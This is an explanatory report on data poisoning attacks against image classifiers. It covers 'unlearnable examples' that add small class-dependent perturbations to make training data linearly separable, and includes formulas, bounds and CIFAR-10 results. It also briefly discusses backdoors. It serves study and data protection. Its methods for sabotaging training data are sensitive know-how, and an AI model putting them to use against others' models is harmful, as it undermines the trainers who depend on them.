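# Data poisoning attacks that make training classes linearly separable along chosen directions

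## What are these attacks, and what does linear separability mean?

Data poisoning is the practice of altering training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it does not work as intended. One family of poisoning attacks targets image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The poisoner adds a faint pattern to each training image, and the pattern depends on the image's class. A classifier trained on the altered images learns to recognise the patterns and little else, so it does very well on images that carry them and badly on ordinary ones. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on ten classes of small photographs. It classified 92.11% of new photographs correctly after training on the originals, but only 12.77% after training on altered copies, when random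 guessing would have scored 10%.

In many of these attacks, the added patterns are linearly separable, which means that a linear classifier, a very simple kind, can tell the classes apart using only those patterns.

### Images as points, classifiers as flat boundaries

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers form a vector *x* with *d* entries, so the image can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space.

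Most experiments use a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of this size, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, with a tenth as many images in each. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. To test larger images, researchers usually use 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs.

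A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = w \cdot x + b$$

The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line when *d* = 2 and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. With *K* classes, each class has its own total, and the predicted class is the one with the largest.

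A labelled set of points is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every point right. For red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, this means that a straight line can be drawn with all the red dots on one side and all the blue dots on the other. If the colours are thoroughly mixed, no such line exists. But moving every red dot up the page and every blue dot down, by more than the dots' vertical scatter, lets a horizontal line separate them however mixed they were before. These attacks plant a shift of this kind in the training data, and in an image the poisoner has thousands of dimensions in which to choose its direction.

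Separability is all or nothing, so it helps to have a number for how close a dataset comes. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, define one, which they call the linear separability rate. It is the highest accuracy that any linear classifier reaches on the set *S* itself:

$$\beta_S = \sup_{f\ \text{linear}} \text{Acc}(f, S)$$

This measure, more plainly called the "linear fit rate", is a training accuracy and involves no unseen images. Zhu and colleagues measured 46.53% for unaltered CIFAR-10 and 31.71% for CIFAR-100, so ordinary photographs are far from linearly separable. Such figures are lower bounds because researchers report the accuracy of one trained linear model, and a better one might exist.

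### What each side can do

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) sets out the threat model that most later work follows. The poisoner has full access to the images they want to alter, but cannot change them again after release. They do not see the rest of the trainer's data or take part in the training. The labels stay unchanged and correct, so a poisoned picture of a cat still looks like a cat and is still labelled "cat". The trainer has the poisoned images, but not the originals or the patterns added to them.

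The trainer also usually gets no warning. Trainers typically check a new model by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training, but here the held-back images carry the same patterns. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained on images with one random pattern per class scored 100% on held-back poisoned images and 10.46% on clean ones.

In experiments, the poisoner often has more power than these rules allow. Huang and colleagues assume that the poisoner controls only part of the training data, but their main results come from altering all of it.

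The poisoner's aim has a standard mathematical form with two levels, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, among others, write essentially as follows:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

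The second line describes the trainer. Each of the *n* training images *x*ᵢ has a label *y*ᵢ and a perturbation δᵢ, which is the change the poisoner adds. The classifier *f* has adjustable parameters θ, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the right label grows. Training picks the parameters θ* that minimize the total loss on the poisoned images. The first line describes the poisoner, who picks the perturbations to maximize the trained classifier's average loss (𝔼 stands for the average) on clean images drawn from the natural distribution 𝒟. The last condition limits each perturbation's size to ε, the budget.

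θ* depends on every δᵢ, so the poisoner would have to train the network again to learn exactly what a small change in the perturbations does. Yu and colleagues call a direct solution intractable for deep networks, and practical methods approximate the problem or replace it with an easier one. The formula doesn't require flat boundaries, but Yu and colleagues later found that several quite different approximations yield almost linearly separable perturbations.

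### How large a change the budget allows

The subscript *p* in the last condition determines how the perturbation's size is measured. The most common choice, *L*∞, caps the change to any single pixel value, usually at 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. The alternative, *L*₂, caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), where δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th of the *d* pixel values. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) lists published methods with Euclidean limits of 1 and of (6/255)√*d*, about 1.30 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 pixel values by the full 8/255 has length 1.74, which exceeds both Euclidean limits. But a Euclidean limit of 1 would let the poisoner change a single pixel value from 0 to 1, which the 8/255 cap forbids.

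These differences matter when comparing attacks. Liu and colleagues tested CUDA, which applies a different filter to each class of images and has no fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, it changed each pixel value by about 21.87/255 on average, and clean test accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images not used in training) fell to 24.74%. When they clipped the changes to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%.

Researchers took the 8/255 budget from earlier work on adversarial examples, where it was considered invisible. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) disputes this with side-by-side pictures, and its experiments use 4/255. Nearly every abstract in this field includes the word "imperceptible", which is best read as "within the budget".

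### One pattern per class or one per image

A class-wise attack adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, so the poisoned image is *x*ᵢ + δ_{yᵢ} and CIFAR-10 requires only ten perturbations. A sample-wise attack computes a separate perturbation δᵢ for each of the 50,000 training images. Huang and colleagues' method reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to 16.42% with class-wise perturbations and 19.93% with sample-wise ones.

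Class-wise patterns take less work to make, and the poisoner can add them to new images of the same class. They are also easier to expose. Yu and colleagues point out that if a single original image leaks, the trainer can subtract it from its poisoned copy to recover the pattern, then remove that pattern from the whole class.

Ten fixed patterns, one per class, give a linear classifier only ten different inputs to tell apart, which it can almost always do. It is more surprising that a linear classifier can also sort 50,000 different sample-wise perturbations by class.

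### Separable patterns do not guarantee separable images

The trainer sees only the sums *x*ᵢ + δᵢ, not the perturbations alone. A linear classifier gives each sum the score *w*·*x*ᵢ + *w*·δᵢ, plus the constant. The perturbation term *w*·δᵢ may separate the classes perfectly by itself, while the photograph term *w*·*x*ᵢ varies so much that the classes' total scores still overlap. On the sheet of paper, the dots have then moved in the right directions but not far enough to separate the classes.

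Measurements on CIFAR-10 show both outcomes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had the original images, so they isolated the perturbations and fitted linear classifiers to them. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the poisoned images. A real trainer, who lacks the originals, can run only the second test.

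| Attack | Linear fit rate of perturbations alone (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Linear fit rate of poisoned images (Hapuarachchi and Xiong) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 53.88% | 48.04% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 99.98% |
| Neural tangent | 100% | 99.79% |
| Robust error-minimising | 100% | 77.82% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 48.75% |

The two figures for clean images differ by almost six points, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The gap is large for the robust error-minimising attack, a variant built to withstand stronger training methods. Its perturbations are perfectly separable, but its images clearly are not. For the autoregressive attack, which builds each pattern pixel by pixel from its neighbours, neither the perturbations nor the images are separable. The attack still works, and Liu and colleagues measured a clean test accuracy of 17.57% after training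 on it.

### How the attack differs from its neighbours

Backdoor attacks also alter training images, but for a different purpose. The attacked model behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small sticker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Accuracy on images without the trigger stays high, which is why Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a way to make data useless. The attacks in this report need no trigger at test time, because the model fails on ordinary images.

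An older line of work inserts a few bad samples and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form separates classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They copied an image of one class, gave it the other class's label, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that most raised the loss on separate clean data, refitting the classifier each time. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single inserted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

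This attack already has the same goal as the two-level objective, and later papers treat it as a predecessor. But the inserted image's label contradicts its starting content, and the adjustments visibly blur the image towards the other digit. The method also relies on the solution of a support vector machine shifting smoothly and predictably as one training point moves, a property that deep networks lack. Huang and colleagues reported that inserted samples had lowered the accuracy of deep networks only slightly. They instead altered every image a little and left the labels unchanged.

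### Sabotage, protection and a confusion of names

Someone may use this technique to ruin another party's model, or to publish photographs without having them used to train a model they never agreed to. Most recent papers start from the second case. Yu and colleagues cite a company that built face recognition from more than three billion images collected without consent. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to lawsuits over scraped pictures, including *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and argues that the courts act only after the misuse, whereas an owner can alter an image before releasing it. The mathematics is the same for either motive, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that firms could use the technique against competitors.

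The names for these attacks depend on the motive. "Availability attacks", "generalisation attacks" and "delusive attacks" come from the poisoning literature, while "unlearnable examples" and "unlearnable data" come from work on protecting data. In protective papers, the data owner is the defender and a trainer who tries to recover the data is the attacker, which reverses the older usage.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues found that some researchers aim for accuracy at the level of random guessing and others for the lowest accuracy possible. Liu and colleagues prefer the first goal, because a model that scores well below chance must have learned something about the images, such as to consistently mistake one class for another.

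Li and colleagues date research on protective uses to 2021. Until 2022 it dealt almost entirely with images. Text, audio, brain-wave recordings and three-dimensional scans followed from 2023, though image classification still dominates. The methods remain fragile. Hapuarachchi and Xiong conclude that simple image transformations undo the neural tangent attack and that competing methods share the weakness. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the trainer first filters out fine detail. There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues list 48 methods for making data unlearnable, and they credit three with external evaluation and none with sustained use.

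## How can a change too small to see separate two classes?

A change of 8/255 is hard to see at any one pixel, but a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. If the poisoner shifts each pixel value in the direction that raises this sum for one class and lowers it for the other, thousands of small changes add up to a large one. The ordinary differences between photographs mostly cancel in the same sum if the poisoner chooses the pattern well.

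### Adding up the changes

To separate two classes, A and B, a poisoner can choose a pattern *s* that assigns +1 or −1 to each of the *d* pixel values, for instance by coin flips. The poisoner then adds ε*s* to every image in class A and subtracts it from every image in class B, so no pixel value changes by more than ε.

To see how far the classes have moved, project each image on the pattern's direction, which reduces the image to one number, its position along that direction. The pattern has *d* entries whose squares all equal 1, so its length is √*d* and the matching unit vector is *u* = *s*/√*d*. An image *x* from class A started at position *u*·*x*. After poisoning, its position is

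$$u\cdot(x+\epsilon s) = u\cdot x + \epsilon\,\frac{s\cdot s}{\sqrt{d}} = u\cdot x + \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

and an image from class B moves to *u*·*x* − ε√*d*. Each pixel contributes only ε/√*d* to the shift, but there are *d* of them. With four pixels and ε = 0.03, four contributions of 0.015 make a shift of 0.06, twice the change to any single pixel. With 3,072 pixel values, the shift is 55 times the change to any one of them.

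If the two classes started with the same average position, the natural place for a boundary is midway between their new averages, ε√*d* from each. If their averages already differed, the original gap either adds to the planted one or reduces it, and the poisoner can swap the signs so that it adds.

The shift's ability to separate the classes depends on how widely clean images scatter along *u*. For a coin-flip pattern, the shift grows with √*d* while the scatter stays roughly constant. The variance of *u*·*x* is a sum over all pairs of pixels, with each pair's covariance multiplied by the sign *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, but the random signs make the covariances between different pixels cancel on average, leaving only the average variance of a single pixel value.

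### Worked numbers

As an illustration, suppose that the positions of clean images along a fine random pattern follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. The shifts at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, are as follows.

| Image format | Pixel values *d* | Shift of each class, ε√*d* | Distance from class average to midpoint, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 784 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
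| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 7 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 49 |

Under these assumptions, about one greyscale image in 4,500 would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. For small colour images, the expected number of errors among 50,000 is practically zero. Real photographs can include more outliers than a Gaussian distribution would produce, so very rare errors are probably more common than calculated here.

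Zhu and colleagues tested a similar set-up with ten classes. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern of ±8/255 and used the ten patterns as the weights of a linear classifier, without any training. It classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned training images correctly. Ten classes are harder to separate than two classes with opposite patterns. Two independent random patterns agree at about half the pixels, so the midpoint between two classes is only 1.23 from each class's average instead of 1.74, and each image could be mistaken for any of nine other classes. Zhu and colleagues also proved that random patterns separate any fixed number of classes, with high probability, once the images are large enough.

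The shift grows with √*d* because the cap applies to each pixel. Under a fixed Euclidean limit of 1, the shift is at most 1 however many pixels the image has. Separability is also less informative for very large images, because a linear classifier in *d* dimensions can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, barring special alignments. For 224 × 224 colour images, about 150,000 clean photographs are therefore already linearly separable. Unlike such a fit, the planted shift also separates new images that carry the patterns.

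### Why a uniform pattern fails

If *s* is +1 everywhere, the poisoner brightens class A and darkens class B. The pattern has the same length, uses the same budget and still moves each class by 1.74 in small colour images. But the classes barely separate, because photographs already differ so much in brightness.

*A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applies principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, to pictures of objects at 40 × 40 pixels. The first direction runs from dark to bright images and accounts for about 24% of the variance. If this direction is close to uniform and single pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, then the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √0.24, or about 0.12. The poisoner can change that average by 0.031. If one class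 is brightened by this amount and the other darkened by it, a boundary midway between the class averages would classify about 60% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Larger images do not make the classes easier to separate along the uniform direction. An image's position along that direction is √*d* times its average brightness, so the natural spread of the images grows at the same rate as the shift.

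Brightness hardly interferes with a fine pattern. If *s* has as many +1s as −1s, brightening the whole image by any amount leaves *u*·*x* unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues made training and validation images differ in brightness by 0.5, sixteen times the budget, a deep network still correctly classified at least 99.84% of the images with random class patterns.

Coarse patterns fall in between. One attack divides the image into 16 regions and shifts all the pixels in a region together, so differences in brightness between regions interfere with the pattern. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, Zhu and colleagues measured a linear fit rate of 89.06% for this attack and 93.15% for sample-wise error-minimising perturbations. At 4/255, the rates were 98.32% and 99.87%. The two attacks differ in more than coarseness, so the comparison is only suggestive. The robust error-minimising attack reached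 69.03% at 4/255, so some perturbations give a low linear fit rate even with the larger budget.

### The general condition

The covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of pixel values varies together across clean images of a class. It gives the scatter along any unit direction *u* as √(*u*ᵀΣ*u*). To move a class as far as possible along *u*, the poisoner adds ε wherever *u* has a positive entry and subtracts ε wherever it has a negative one. This yields a shift of ε(|*u*₁| + … + |*u*_d|), and the quantity that matters is the ratio

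$$r(u) = \frac{\epsilon\,(|u_1|+\dots+|u_d|)}{\sqrt{u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,u}}$$

With Gaussian scatter, a ratio of 1 puts 84% of the images on the correct side of the midpoint, and a ratio of 3 puts 99.9%. The numerator is largest, at ε√*d*, when all the entries of *u* have the same size, and smallest, at ε, when *u* involves a single pixel value. A good direction therefore spreads over many pixels, and the images naturally vary little along it.

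The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it (*Learning with Covariance Matrices*, 2026). Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, found that these variances span a factor of more than a million in many image datasets. In CIFAR-10, according to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), they fall roughly as the rank to the power −1.35 between the 11th component and the 200th, so the variance along the 200th is about one-fiftieth of that along the 11th.

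Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how much of CIFAR-10's variance lies in different groups of components. The table combines these shares with the illustrative standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value. The ratios are upper limits because they use the full shift of 1.74. A direction with Gaussian entries would get about 80% of that shift.

| Principal components of CIFAR-10 | Share of variance | Typical standard deviation along one component | Largest shift divided by standard deviation |
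|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 17 to 512 | 26% | 0.32 | 5 |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 0.04 | 45 |
| 2,049 to 3,072 only | 0.02% | 0.006 | 280 |

A perturbation within the budget is small compared with the natural variation along a typical component among the first 16, but a small fraction of the budget would be enough to separate the classes along the last thousand. Ramesh and colleagues found that the low-variance components correspond to high spatial frequencies, which are patterns that alternate over a few pixels. They also drew repeated samples of 5,000 to 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 and found that the low-variance components span similar subspaces each time, though less consistently than the leading ones. A poisoner who holds only part of a dataset could therefore estimate these directions for the rest.

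Low-variance directions help even when the pattern is random, because the trainer's linear classifier need not use the pattern itself as its weights. Under a Gaussian model, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the perturbation, so they emphasise the parts of the pattern that fall where clean images vary least. A random pattern has about a third of its squared length in the last 1,024 components. That part alone shifts each class by ε√1,024, or 1.0, against a scatter of about 0.006. The midpoint is then more than 160 standard deviations from each average, compared with 7 along the full pattern. This fits another result from Zhu and colleagues. The untrained classifier made 37 errors on images with random patterns, but a trained linear classifier reached 100% accuracy.

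Directions with low variance can still help a network recognise objects. Prach and Lampert trained a network on components 513 to 3,072 alone, which reached about 85% accuracy on test images reduced to the same components. A network trained on only the first 16 components, which hold 36 times as much variance, reached 43%. Deep networks can evidently learn from faint signals, including planted ones.

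A well-chosen perturbation can also work when the limit on each pixel's change is smaller. At 2/255, a random pattern shifts small colour images by only 0.43, or 1.7 standard deviations in the illustration. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports a clean test accuracy of 11.0% on CIFAR-10 after training on images with optimised perturbations of that size. Accuracy was 15.5% when the trainer first filtered out fine detail, the obvious defence against a poisoner who uses only the lowest-variance directions.

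### Directions that clean images never use

If clean images do not vary along *u* at all, the denominator of the ratio is zero, and any shift between the classes, however small, separates them perfectly. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every clean image of a handwritten digit. If the poisoner brightens it slightly in class A and leaves it black in class B, a linear classifier can determine the label from that pixel without using the other 783.

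A poisoner can also create such a direction. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, overwrote each image's content along chosen directions. For two classes with labels *y* = ±1, the method amounts to

$$x' = x - (u\cdot x)\,u + \epsilon y\,u$$

where ε is now a length along *u* instead of a per-pixel cap. Every image ends up at exactly +ε or −ε, so the classes are separable for any ε above zero. But the change has to cancel the original content *u*·*x* as well, so it stays small only where the images varied little to begin with.

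Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues encoded the ten classes along several directions, with ε = 0.05. Perfect separability was not enough to make the attack effective. Clean test accuracy was very low when they planted the signal along directions that ResNet-18 learns easily, but the network generalised almost perfectly when they used directions it learns slowly.

In practice, image files also limit how small the shift can be. A shift of length 0.05, spread evenly over the 1,024 pixels of one colour channel, changes each value by 0.0016. This is less than half a step on the 256-level scale, so rounding would erase it.

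*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who inserts a single training sample to create a backdoor. It proves that if the sample lies along an unused direction, where clean data have zero mean and zero variance, the poisoned linear model makes the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one. The model's weight on that direction has no effect on clean images because they have no component along it. In this setting, the other training samples still teach the model to recognise the real classes, whereas marking every image removes much of the need to learn them. The paper also cites a proof that, for normally distributed data, the direction of smallest variance is the most effective one for a backdoor.

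### What clipping takes away

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so software clips anything outside this range. The derivation above and the proof by Zhu and colleagues both leave out clipping. Clipping does not affect mid-tone pixels, but it means a pure black pixel can only become brighter.

Consider the black background of a handwritten digit. In class A, the background pixels where *s* is +1 rise to ε, and those where *s* is −1 stay at 0. In class B, the reverse happens. About half of the background's contribution to the shift is lost in each class. If a fraction *b* of the pixel values is pure black, and the pattern is balanced there, each class moves by

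$$\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\left(1-\frac{b}{2}\right)$$

When 80% of the pixels in a 28 × 28 image are black, the shift falls from 0.88 to 0.53. If the scatter stays at 0.25, the midpoint is 2.1 standard deviations from each average instead of 3.5, and the error rate rises from about 0.02% to nearly 2%. Pure white areas have the same effect.

These figures describe a classifier that uses the whole pattern as its weights. Pixels that are black in every clean image don't naturally vary, so even the half of the pattern that survives clipping there can separate the classes perfectly. Clipping does more damage at pixels that are black in some images and bright in others.

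### A different threat: inserted poison

A ratio of gap to scatter also helps explain when linear classifiers resist the older kind of attack, which inserts a few bad samples. Suya, Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), inserting samples equal to 3% of the training set. These samples have no per-pixel budget and can have any label and lie anywhere in a permitted region, such as all images with values between 0 and 1.

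Suya and colleagues solved a one-dimensional version of the problem exactly. Two classes follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and the inserted points must lie within a fixed interval. An optimal attack puts these points at the two ends of the interval, each with the label of the class on the opposite side. If the points influence the classifier strongly enough, it reverses direction, and its accuracy can fall from 98% to 2%. Otherwise, the attack only shifts the decision boundary. A wider gap between the classes, a smaller spread and a shorter interval each make the data harder to poison in typical settings.

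For data with many dimensions, Suya and colleagues proved that the poisoned classifier's error is at most the clean classifier's average loss plus a penalty, which grows with the share of inserted samples and with the width of the permitted region along the classifier's weights. For several real datasets, they then divided the gap between the class averages by the standard deviation along those weights. This ratio was 6.92 for handwritten sixes and nines, where the best known attacks raised a support vector machine's error by 2.7 percentage points. It was 1.18 for the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails, where the error rose by 31.9 points. They describe the relationship between the ratio and the rise in error as a correlation and leave its cause open.

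A gap of 6.92 standard deviations puts the midpoint about 3.5 standard deviations from each average, the same distance as the planted shift in the greyscale illustration. By this measure, an 8/255 pattern separates two arbitrary sets of small greyscale images about as well as the digits' shapes separate sixes from nines. A wide natural gap protects against inserted samples, but a poisoner who can alter every image can still open another gap in a direction where the clean images hardly vary.

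## How does the attack extend to many classes and to colour images?

Two classes can share a single pattern with opposite signs. With more classes, the attacker usually gives each class *k* its own pattern *v*ₖ. A linear classifier can then use the patterns as its weights and pick the class with the largest score *v*ₖ·*x*.

Suppose that an image *x* belongs to class *y*, so the poisoner adds *v*_y to it. Its score for the right class then beats its score for another class *k* by

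$$(v_y - v_k)\cdot(x+v_y) = \big(v_y\cdot v_y - v_k\cdot v_y\big) + (v_y-v_k)\cdot x$$

The classifier is right if this difference is positive for every other class. The bracket depends only on the patterns, and it is large when they are long and overlap little (*v*ₖ·*v*_y is small). The last term comes from the photograph and can have either sign. The poisoner therefore needs patterns that barely overlap and along which photographs vary little.

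### Why not use one direction for all the classes?

One direction could in principle serve any number of classes, but ten fit only if photographs hardly vary along it. For small colour images and a budget of 8/255, the poisoner could space ten classes evenly from −1.74 to +1.74 along the direction, which puts neighbouring classes only 0.39 apart. With a natural scatter of 0.25, the figure used earlier for illustration, the midpoint between neighbours would lie 0.8 standard deviations from each class's average, and the classifier would make many mistakes. If each of the ten classes had its own random pattern instead, the midpoint between any two would lie 4.9 standard deviations from each average.

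This arrangement also shows that "linearly separable" can mean several things when there are more than two classes. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) distinguishes pairwise separability, where a flat boundary can split any two classes, from one-vs-rest separability, where a flat boundary can split each class from all the others together. The largest-score rule, which the linear fit rate uses, sets a condition stricter than pairwise separability but less strict than one-vs-rest. For example, if three classes sit in a row along a line, no single flat boundary separates the middle class from both neighbours, but a classifier with one score per class can still classify every point correctly.

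### Why there is room for many patterns

Two patterns are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if their dot product is zero. For patterns of ±ε, this means that they agree at exactly half of the pixel values. A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for only 3,072 exactly orthogonal patterns, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal, and coin flips are enough to find them. The cosine of the angle between two random patterns averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or 0.018 for small colour images. The angle is therefore usually within a degree or two of 90°. A standard bound limits the exceptions:

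$$P\big(|\cos\theta| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/2}$$

With *t* = 0.2, a poisoner could draw 20 trillion patterns for small colour images and still expect fewer than one pair to be less than 78° apart. Real datasets need far fewer patterns. Ten classes give 45 pairs of patterns, and the closest pair is typically about 88° apart. A hundred classes give 4,950 pairs, and the closest is typically about 86° apart.

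Designing the patterns carefully, instead of choosing their signs by coin flips, would help the poisoner only a little. With ten classes, the best design gives five classes a plus and five a minus at each pixel value, so 25 of the 45 pairs of classes have opposite signs there. Two patterns can therefore differ at no more than 56% of the pixel values on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. The distance from a class average to the midpoint would rise from 1.23 to at most 1.30. For 100 classes, the limit is 1.24.

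### From 10 classes to 100

The main change is that each image has 99 rival classes instead of nine, so it has eleven times as many chances to land on the wrong side of a boundary. Under the Gaussian illustration, the expected number of errors among 50,000 images rises from 0.2 to about 2. Raising the budget slightly, from 8/255 to about 8.7/255, would be enough to cancel this increase because Gaussian tails fall off so quickly.

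Real attacks differ in how well they extend to many classes and colour images. Zhu and colleagues measured linear fit rates for poisoned images from three datasets, including TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. The error-maximising attack in the table perturbs images to raise a trained network's loss.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
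|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53% | 31.71% | 49.38% |
| Random, class-wise | 100.0% | 99.86% | 100.0% |
| 16 regions, class-wise | 99.87% | 98.39% | 99.54% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.37% | 99.93% |
| Error-maximising | 82.48% | 37.41% | 63.89% |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49% | 40.25% | 73.44% |

Images poisoned with random patterns are almost as linearly separable in CIFAR-100 as in CIFAR-10. For the two attacks whose images were only partly separable with ten classes, separability falls most of the way to the level of clean images with 100 classes. A linear classifier fits TinyImageNet better than CIFAR-100 in every row, including the one for clean images, even though TinyImageNet has twice as many classes. Its images have four times as many pixel values, which probably explains much of the difference.

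### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem by Zhu and colleagues on random patterns puts a number on how large the images must be. Take any *N* images with pixel values between 0 and 1, in *C* classes. Give each class a pattern whose *d* entries are +ε or −ε by independent coin flips. Then

$$P(\text{poisoned set is linearly separable}) \ \ge\ 1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

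The proof uses the patterns as weights and tracks three contributions to the scores:

- The pattern's product with itself adds exactly *d*ε² to the score for the right class.
- The overlap *v*ₖ·*v*_y with another class's pattern stays below *d*ε²/4, except with probability at most *e*^(−*d*/32).
- The photograph's own contribution to any score stays between −*d*ε²/3 and +*d*ε²/3, except with probability at most 2*e*^(−*d*ε²/18).

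If no exception occurs, the right class scores more than 2/3 of *d*ε². Every other class scores less than 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 of *d*ε², so the right class has the highest score. Adding up the probabilities of the exceptions over all *N* images and *C* classes gives the bound.

The bound gives no useful guarantee for CIFAR-10. With *d* = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, *d*ε²/18 is only 0.17, so the first exponential term is 0.85. Doubling it and multiplying by *NC* = 500,000 gives about 845,000, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability is about −845,000. For the same *N*, *C* and ε, the bound is positive only when *d* exceeds about 253,000, roughly the size of a 290 × 290 colour image. The number of classes has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. With 100 classes, the required *d* is about 295,000.

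Yet in the experiment described earlier, the same classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 images right. Much of the gap between the theorem and the experiment arises because the proof assumes only that no pixel value exceeds 1. It therefore has to cover an all-white image, which can add a lot to a score by chance. A linear classifier can add a constant to each score to cancel the contribution of the average image, and what remains typically varies by about 0.25 per pixel value. For images of typical contrast, this change alone would cut the required *d* by a factor of 16, to about 16,000. The proof also sets fixed limits of a quarter and a third and adds up all the exceptions as if they never overlapped. The theorem is best read as describing how separability scales with image size, since the evidence for small images comes from the experiment.

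### Patterns made of regions

A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers patterns that are constant over each of *k* regions. It gives the same bound, with *k* in place of *d*. For a dataset like CIFAR-10, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing with fewer than about 253,000 regions, far more than the 1,024 pixels in each image. Yet patterns with 16 regions gave a linear fit rate of 99.87%.

To make the patterns, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, drew a random sign for each of red, green and blue in each region, and shifted every pixel in the region by 8/255 in those directions. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, or full passes through the training data, and recorded its clean test accuracy during training.

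| Regions per image | Clean test accuracy at the end | Highest clean test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.79% | 75.83% |
| 2 | 31.14% | 34.96% |
| 4 | 11.45% | 24.51% |
| 16 | 20.32% | 24.54% |
| 64 | 13.00% | 33.21% |
| 128 | 12.22% | 44.26% |
| 1,024 (every pixel separate) | 11.64% | 66.58% |

Four regions are enough to bring the final accuracy close to random guessing. Coarse patterns have a larger advantage in the last column. With a separate colour shift at every pixel, the network at one point in training classified two-thirds of clean images correctly, so anyone who stopped training then would have had a fairly useful model.

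The one-region result is a poor test of coarse patterns, because three signs allow only eight different colour shifts. At least two of the ten classes must share a shift, so no classifier could fully separate the classes by the perturbation. Ten random draws produce about six different shifts on average. Two regions allow 64 patterns, but there is still about a 50% chance that at least two classes share one.

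The same paper tried smooth random patterns made from the lowest spatial frequencies. Final accuracy ranged from 29% to 49%, so these patterns generally worked less well than regions with sharp edges.

### Building separable noise from patches

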